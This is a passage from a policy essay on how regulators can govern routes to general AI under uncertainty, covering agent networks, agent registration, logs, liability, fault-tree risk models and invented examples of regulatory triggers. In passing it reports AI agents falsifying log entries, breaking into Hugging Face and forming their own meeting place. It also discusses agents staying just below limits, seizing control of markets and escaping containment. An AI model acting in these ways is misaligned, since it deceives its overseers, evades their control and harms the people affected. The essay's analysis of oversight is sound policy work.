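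Compute thresholds could miss such a network. If developers trained 1,000 specialist models with 10^22 FLOP each, the total would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25, but each model would be below even the EU's lower threshold of 10^23. Rules for large developers would cover a network that one company uses internally, but not one made up of products from hundreds of small firms.

A patchwork AGI might also have no release date. It could develop gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better coordinator. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve problems in many subjects that none of their members can solve alone, and for clusters of agents that keep working closely together. To detect these signs, a regulator would need information about traffic between agents, which is spread across many companies' computers. One advantage over open release is that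 companies could still break up the network by cutting its connections, if they acted in time and controlled the computers involved.

### Rules for the places where agents meet

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade in controlled markets and reach the internet and the financial system only through monitored channels. Automatic brakes would slow or stop activity when it surged, as they do on stock exchanges, and a small charge on each interaction would discourage agents from flooding the market. Tomašev and colleagues think this might make a network easier to govern than a single AGI, since regulators can set rules for visible transactions without having to understand a model's internal workings.

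The main drawback of isolation is that it makes agents less useful. A travel agent that can't reach an airline can't book a flight, but every outside connection is also a way for harm to spread. Requiring human approval for important actions would help, but it would slow everything down, and people couldn't keep up with millions of requests. Safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive, so customers may choose less careful ones unless certification gives the safer ones a market advantage.

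Agents might learn to stay just below any fixed limit. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore keep some limits secret, which would make it hard for an honest business to find out why its agents had stopped working. The organisation that ran the market would also become very powerful, and a company or the network itself might try to take control of it. OpenAI's agents set up their own meeting place, so rules for official markets would do little unless the companies that run agents had good internal security.

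### Registering agents

Anyone who loses money in a deal with an agent needs to know whom to sue. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) draws a comparison with company registration, which gives the public a name and an address for legal papers. Governments could require a similar public record for each agent. If businesses had to check the record before dealing with an agent, cancelling its registration would work as a kind of off-switch, because the agent would lose most of its customers.

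A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would create such a register for agents that serve consumers. According to Senator Mark Warner's office (2026), the Federal Trade Commission would run it, and agents would have to show websites that they had valid authorisation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says that large platforms would have to let registered agents act for their users, and that agent providers would certify that they met privacy and security duties. Tech Policy Press describes the bill as a consumer-protection measure that also aims to increase competition. The bill isn't designed to detect a group of agents with dangerous abilities.

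Estonia's plan is narrower. Its cabinet approved a bill on 12 November that would let people register an "agent code", which authorities could use to check whom an agent was acting for (Teige, *Estonia’s Code for AI*, 2026). The government first meant to include companies and allow several agents per person, but for now it has limited the plan to one agent per individual. Experts still think the register could create security risks and miss its goals (Daily Baltic, *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous*, 2026). One code per person also couldn't describe a network in which that person's agent hires ten others.

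Registration puts privacy at risk. At its latest meeting, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, discussed how to identify agents. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks what this would mean for the people behind them. If an agent used the same identification code at a pharmacy, a bank and a political website, anyone who combined their records could learn a lot about its owner. Separate codes for each site would reduce the problem but make it harder to see which agents were working together.

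The agents of most concern may never register. Loosemore (2026) warns in *Know Your Agent* that an agent using a customer's own browser may look exactly like the customer. He recommends safeguards on the action itself, such as spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the customer and a way to undo the result. These work whether or not the agent identifies itself. A register might have helped Hugging Face trace the July attack, but it wouldn't have stopped the agents from breaking in.

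### Logs and liability

Investigators need a record of what each agent requested and received to trace harm through a network. The AI AGENT Act would require agents to keep such records in real time and bar them from delegating authority to another agent without permission, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents*. The permission rule would achieve little if users could approve everything in advance, but requiring approval for each delegation would make large networks impractical.

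Logs can be expensive to analyse. In the OpenAI investigation, Wijk and colleagues spent roughly $400,000 worth of AI usage in six days analysing the message board and about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of words or word-parts long. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, although every case the investigators found was a small test. Companies therefore need to store logs where agents can't alter them. Logs that cover several companies would contain customers' private data and trade secrets, so the law would have to limit who could read them.

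Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm even if regulators haven't foreseen it. Suppose Agent B supplies an outdated filing, the other agents process it correctly, and an investor loses $1 million. The law could make the company that deployed Agent A pay, and leave it to recover the money from B's owner. Companies would then have good reason to choose reliable partners and keep records. Tomašev and colleagues cite corporate law as a precedent, because a firm can be liable even when no single employee is to blame.

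Small companies would need insurance, and insurers have little experience to base their prices on. Some companies might stop using outside agents and buy everything from one large developer, which would reduce competition. Liability also works poorly when a network has no coordinator. If thousands of agents react to one another and cause a financial crash, each owner may have acted reasonably. An insurance fund that all owners pay into could compensate victims, but careful owners would pay for careless ones unless insurers could tell them apart.

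## How should regulators divide their effort when the route is uncertain?

A government has to hire inspectors, testers and lawyers before it knows which route will lead to AGI. If it assigns them all to monitor large training runs, it may miss a cheap new method. If it divides them evenly among the six routes, it will spend as much on brain emulation as on scaling, even though brain emulation is very unlikely to come first. Risk analysts have methods for choices like this, some of which are useful even when the probabilities are little more than guesses.

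### A tree of events

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses a fault tree, a diagram that engineers also use to study accidents at nuclear power plants. The event to avoid is at the top, in this case a superintelligent AI causing a global catastrophe. Below it are the events that could cause it, then the causes of those events, and so on. The events under an AND gate must all happen to cause the event above it, while any one event under an OR gate is enough.

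Near the top are six conditions, joined by AND:

- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- People create an AI that can start the process.
- Efforts to contain the AI fail.
- People fail to give it safe goals.
- It doesn't develop safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

The catastrophe requires several conditions to hold, so preventing any one of them would prevent it. The second condition can be met by any of several routes, including human-level AGI (which might emerge from a network of AIs), an AI that specialises in AI research, a system partly modelled on the brain, and whole brain emulation. Emulation requires scanning, translation and simulation, so blocking brain scanning would close that route but leave the others open.

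Barrett and Baum then connected possible safety measures to the branches they would affect. One measure is a review board that can stop or redirect risky research. They drew a separate arrow from the board to each branch because the board may work well on one and badly on another. They suggest it might be more effective against brain-inspired AI, which could require a large project, than against a network that grows out of existing infrastructure. If Byrnes is right that brain-like AGI could run on a single graphics card, a review board would be much less effective on that branch than they supposed.

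A regulator can use the tree to look for the measure that cuts the most branches. Research on safe goals does well by this standard, because the condition about goals applies whichever kind of AI comes first. Barrett and Baum didn't rank the measures. They were unsure whether some safety measures belonged under an AND gate or an OR gate, because nobody knows whether one good measure is enough or several have to work together. Their tree also covers only AI that takes control from people, so it leaves out people who misuse open models.

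### Putting numbers on the tree

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) tentatively assigned some, treating three of the six conditions as certain and estimating the others from the writings of Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who is more optimistic than Bostrom.

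| Condition | From Bostrom's arguments | From Goertzel's arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 60% | 50% |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 90% | 40% |
| The AI doesn't develop safe goals by itself | 95% | 50% |
| All three | 51% | 10% |

When they weighted each argument by how convincing they found it, they got 25%. They warned that they had put little effort into the estimates and that many could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

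Even if the model's estimates are wrong, halving the chance of any one condition halves the total probability, whether that total was 51% or 10%, because the model multiplies the conditions together. The same isn't true of the routes. Only one route has to succeed, so halving the chance of an unlikely one barely lowers the total. A regulator therefore needs some idea of how likely each route is before putting much effort into a measure that affects only one of them.

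A measure can also help with one condition and hurt another. Cutting an AI off from the outside world makes it easier to contain, but Baum and colleagues point out that the AI might then learn less about human values.

### An invented example with two triggers

Suppose a regulator can choose between two legal triggers. One covers any system trained with more than a set amount of computation, and the other covers any system that shows dangerous abilities in a test. The numbers in this example are invented.

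| | Scaling | New method | Emulation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of coming first | 80% | 15% | 5% | |
| Caught by the compute trigger | 90% | 20% | 0% | 75% |
| Caught by the ability trigger | 60% | 60% | 30% | 58.5% |
| Caught by at least one trigger | 96% | 68% | 30% | 88.5% |

The overall figure for the compute trigger is 0.80 × 90 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.05 × 0 = 75. The last row assumes the two triggers fail independently. With scaling, for example, the compute trigger misses 10% of cases and the ability trigger misses 40% of those, so 4% escape both. But a developer who hides a training run may also avoid the tests. If the failures overlap as much as they can, the two triggers together catch 82.5%, which is still better than either alone.

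Now suppose the chances are 40% for scaling, 50% for a new method and 10% for emulation. The compute trigger catches 46% and the ability trigger 57%, so their ranking reverses although neither trigger has changed. Together they catch about 75%.

The regulator doesn't need a precise forecast to choose a trigger. If the chance of emulation stays at 5%, the ability trigger is better only when the chance of scaling is below about 56%. Experts who disagree over whether the chance of scaling is 70% or 85% would therefore recommend the same trigger.

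A regulator should rank measures both by the chance that their route comes first and by what they add to the measures already in place. With the original chances, adding the ability trigger to the compute trigger raises the total by 13.5 percentage points. A second compute rule that caught the same systems as the first would add nothing, even though it would score 75% by itself.

The example leaves out timing. A compute trigger can apply before training starts, while an ability trigger usually can't apply until there is a model to test, so the two aren't equally useful even when both would catch a system. The example also counts only the first system to arrive, and a slower route could still produce a dangerous one later.

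### If nobody can give the chances

A single probability can hide how little anyone knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) gives the example of a six-sided die with three visible sides, one marked with a star and two blank. Based on the visible sides, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3, but the die could have as few as one star or as many as four. Lohn thinks uncertainty about AI is mostly of this kind, and suggests asking experts to rate the strength of the evidence for an outcome separately from the strength of the evidence against it.

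There is good evidence that emulation won't come first, since the maps and recordings it needs are decades away. There is little evidence either way about whether someone will find a much cheaper learning method. A low probability for such a method would therefore mostly reflect ignorance, and a regulator should be readier to revise it than a low probability for emulation.

*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes two rules that climate economists use to choose between options when nobody can assign probabilities. The max-min rule picks the option with the best worst case. In the invented example, the worst case is 0% for the compute trigger and 30% for the ability trigger, so the rule picks the ability trigger. The rule often gives overly cautious answers, and here emulation, the least likely route, would determine the choice.

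Under the min-max regret rule, the regulator compares each option with the best choice for each route and picks the one with the smallest maximum shortfall. If scaling comes first, the ability trigger catches 30 points less than the compute trigger. If a new method comes first, the compute trigger catches 40 points less than the ability trigger. The regulator would therefore choose the ability trigger under this rule too. The regulator should know that the case for the compute trigger depends on a forecast that scaling is likely to come first, though that forecast is reasonable at the end of 2026.

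### Technique or ability?

Schuett reached a similar preference through a legal argument in a 2019 paper on the scope of AI regulation, later revised. A legal definition should be precise, easy to understand, practical to apply, and able to remain usable as technology advances. Definitions based on abilities do well on the last point, while those based on today's techniques may become outdated. Schuett therefore thinks that rules for AGI should be based on the risks they are meant to reduce, and should probably focus more on abilities than on techniques.

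Definitions based on abilities can cover too many systems. Schuett notes that industrial robots and vending machines can both move objects, though their risks are very different. Schuett's suggested definition for AGI rules, the ability to "iteratively improve its own performance", is also too broad because it could cover AlphaZero, which improved at chess by playing against itself. Legislators could narrow it by adding a second condition, such as the ability to improve at AI research.

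A more serious objection, which also applies to the ability trigger in the example, is that nobody can test an ability until the system exists. Testing at several points during training shortens the delay. Scaling curves give some warning of how good a larger model will be, but a new learning method would have no track record to predict from.

*LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) agrees with Heim and Koessler that regulators should use training compute as a first filter and tests of ability as a complement. The filter would miss a new method that needed very little computation, so the regulator would need another way to learn of it, such as a report from the developer or a member of its staff.

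### Measures that work on any route

Suppose a hotline for AI company employees would catch 30% (also an invented figure) of dangerous systems on every route. That rate is the same under any forecast and is lower than either trigger's in the example. But if the hotline works independently of the triggers, it adds about 3.5 percentage points to their combined total under the first forecast and 7.4 under the second, so it helps more when the regulator has bet on the wrong route.

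About 80 people from government, industry and research met at the US Capitol in September 2025 to discuss "no-regrets" actions, which are worth taking whatever happens. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports strong agreement on such actions, including independent testing, emergency plans and ways for companies to share information with the government. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AGI takes, while keeping its options open.

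Incident reports are one such measure. They can reveal risks nobody predicted, whether from a huge model or a group of small agents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), from the state's expert working group, proposed a system modelled on those in healthcare and transport. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users, according to Mondaq's *California Releases Comprehensive Report for AI Governance*. The hard part is defining an incident. A narrow definition leaves out near misses, as SB 53's did with the Hugging Face attack, but a broad one may produce more reports than officials have the staff to read.

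Whistleblower protection helps most when the danger is inside a company and outsiders have nothing to measure. Arnold and colleagues would protect employees who disclose a risk to public safety even if nobody has broken a law or company policy. This matters for new methods, since a discovery could be both dangerous and legal. They also want a clear reporting process, so warnings reach someone who can act on them. Whistleblowers are less help against very small groups, since a team of three friends may have no one willing to report the others.

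Testers can assess the abilities of a scaled-up model, an emulation or a network of agents, though they would have to adapt their tests. The government needs its own specialists to do this work, and it can hire and train them before it knows which kind of system they will test.

The power to update triggers lets a regulator correct a bad forecast. When California's governor vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that any framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", according to the California State Assembly. Arnold and colleagues suggest that legislators state the law's purpose, require regular reviews, and assign the updating to a body with enough information and expertise. A clear statement of purpose also limits the regulator's power, because a company could challenge a new trigger unrelated to the risk named in the statute.

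Legislators can keep regulation flexible by setting broad principles first and detailed rules later. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends this for frontier AI because regulators don't yet know which safety practices work best. A principle such as "secure the model against theft" still makes sense if the technology changes, while a required security procedure may not. However, companies would be less certain what the law required, and enforcement would cost more. This approach depends on developers being able to cope with that uncertainty and on regulators watching them closely. Large companies with legal departments can probably cope, but a small group with a new method may need specific instructions.

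### Signs that the leading route is changing

Participants at the Capitol meeting wanted the government to watch for abilities that matter to national security, such as automating much of research or working alone for long periods. These abilities would show that dangerous systems were getting closer, but not which route was leading to them. A regulator also needs signs that distinguish the routes, so that it can reassign its staff in time.

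| Sign | What it would suggest | Who would probably see it first |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs improve models much less than the scaling curves predict | Scaling is weakening | Leading developers |
| A small model matches a standard one with a tenth of the computation, at several scales | A new learning method | Its inventors |
| New generations of models arrive faster without more researchers or chips | Automated research | Leading developers |
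| A model built from a mouse's brain map predicts activity that nobody used to fit it | Emulation | Neuroscientists |
| Mixed groups of agents regularly solve problems that the best single agent can't | Many systems together | Companies that run agents |
| Open models match new dangerous abilities within weeks instead of months | Open release | Public testers |

Most of these signs appear inside companies first, so regulators will see them late unless the law requires companies to report them. The scientific signs are easier to follow because researchers usually publish their results.

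Investment is an early but unreliable sign of which route will succeed. Researchers are putting billions of dollars into alternatives to scaled-up language models, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Their spending shows that serious people think these alternatives could work, but investors have put far more into scaling.

Forecasts can change faster than a regulator can hire. Between February and late April 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus moved its date for AGI from March 2030 to November 2032. The American Enterprise Institute's *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025) linked the change to growing doubts about language models and cited a RAND report that advised the United States to back several technical approaches to AGI. The mathematics results of 2026 then made language models look much stronger. An agency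 that had moved staff away from language models in April 2025 would have had to move many of them back.

It makes sense for regulators to decide beforehand how they would respond to each sign. One confirmed tenfold gain in efficiency might lead them to begin a confidential review, and a second from an unrelated team might lead them to move testers away from large training runs. This would be slower than reacting to every announcement, but it would prevent a single exaggerated claim, such as Eon's "uploaded" fly, from redirecting the whole agency.

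### Covering too much and too little

The cost of covering too much depends mostly on what the rule requires. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that screening every new model for dangerous abilities costs $100 million a year and a disaster would cost $100 billion. Screening pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. If the rule instead costs $10 billion a year by delaying useful products, it has to cut that chance by more than 10 points. A government can therefore apply a cheap test to many models, but it needs much better evidence to justify a ban.

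Qureshi warns that excessive regulation can last a long time. According to Qureshi, American regulators approved no new nuclear reactors after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 until 2012, and innovation stalled for decades. High construction costs also contributed, but the example shows that governments may be slow to correct an excessive rule even when the law allows it. Reviews should consider loosening triggers as well as tightening them, and the strictest rules could expire unless legislators renew them.

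Qureshi adds that any of several approaches to AI could turn out best, and nobody can tell which in advance. A law that only a few large companies could comply with might stop small groups from finding better methods. Someone worried about a new method could use the same uncertainty to argue for watching small groups more closely. A light requirement, such as a short test or a confidential report, partly satisfies both concerns.

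Regulation that covers too little costs less at first, but the mistake may be impossible to correct. Exempting small companies, for example, saves them money but can leave out an important developer. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) reports that Bommasani and colleagues warned for this reason against thresholds based on a developer's properties, such as its number of employees, and considered training compute perhaps the most attractive kind of threshold. But compute thresholds can also leave out important developers, so the choice depends partly on which developers it would be less harmful to miss.

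### Is it enough to regulate uses?

Regulating how people use AI would avoid much of the forecasting problem. A law against discrimination in hiring applies whether the hiring software is a language model, an emulation or a network of agents. Schuett cites the legal scholars Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley, who made this point about self-driving cars. They argue that the law should focus on whether the car drives unsafely, and that a court shouldn't have to decide whether it counts as a robot.

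Qureshi compares AI to the spreadsheet, which criminals also use. Governments protect institutions against crime rather than banning spreadsheets. Like Toner, Qureshi would respond to misuse of AI with stronger defences, which help against attackers whichever route leads to general-purpose AI.

Regulating uses still requires foresight, as Ball and Ramakrishnan objected. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that regulators face deep uncertainty whether they target model development or applications, because nobody can reliably predict what AI systems will be able to do or what harm they will cause.

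The July 2026 attack shows a more basic limit of rules about use. Nobody was using OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, and breaking into a company's computers was already illegal. A penalty can make a developer more careful next time, but it comes too late if the first failure is a catastrophe. Such rules also have little effect on a terrorist who expects to die or a criminal in a country that won't prosecute.

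Qureshi's case against regulating developers relied partly on evidence from 2024, when AI had caused very little harm and a RAND exercise found that language models didn't measurably increase the risk of a biological attack. OpenAI's later biology ratings and the 2026 tests of open models have made that evidence outdated.

Even in 2024, Qureshi thought rules about use were not enough. Because AI might start to improve itself rapidly, Qureshi accepted that developers should disclose large training runs and that large data centres should check who their customers are. These rules suit a route that depends on increasing computing power, but they would not reveal a new method that runs on a few chips.
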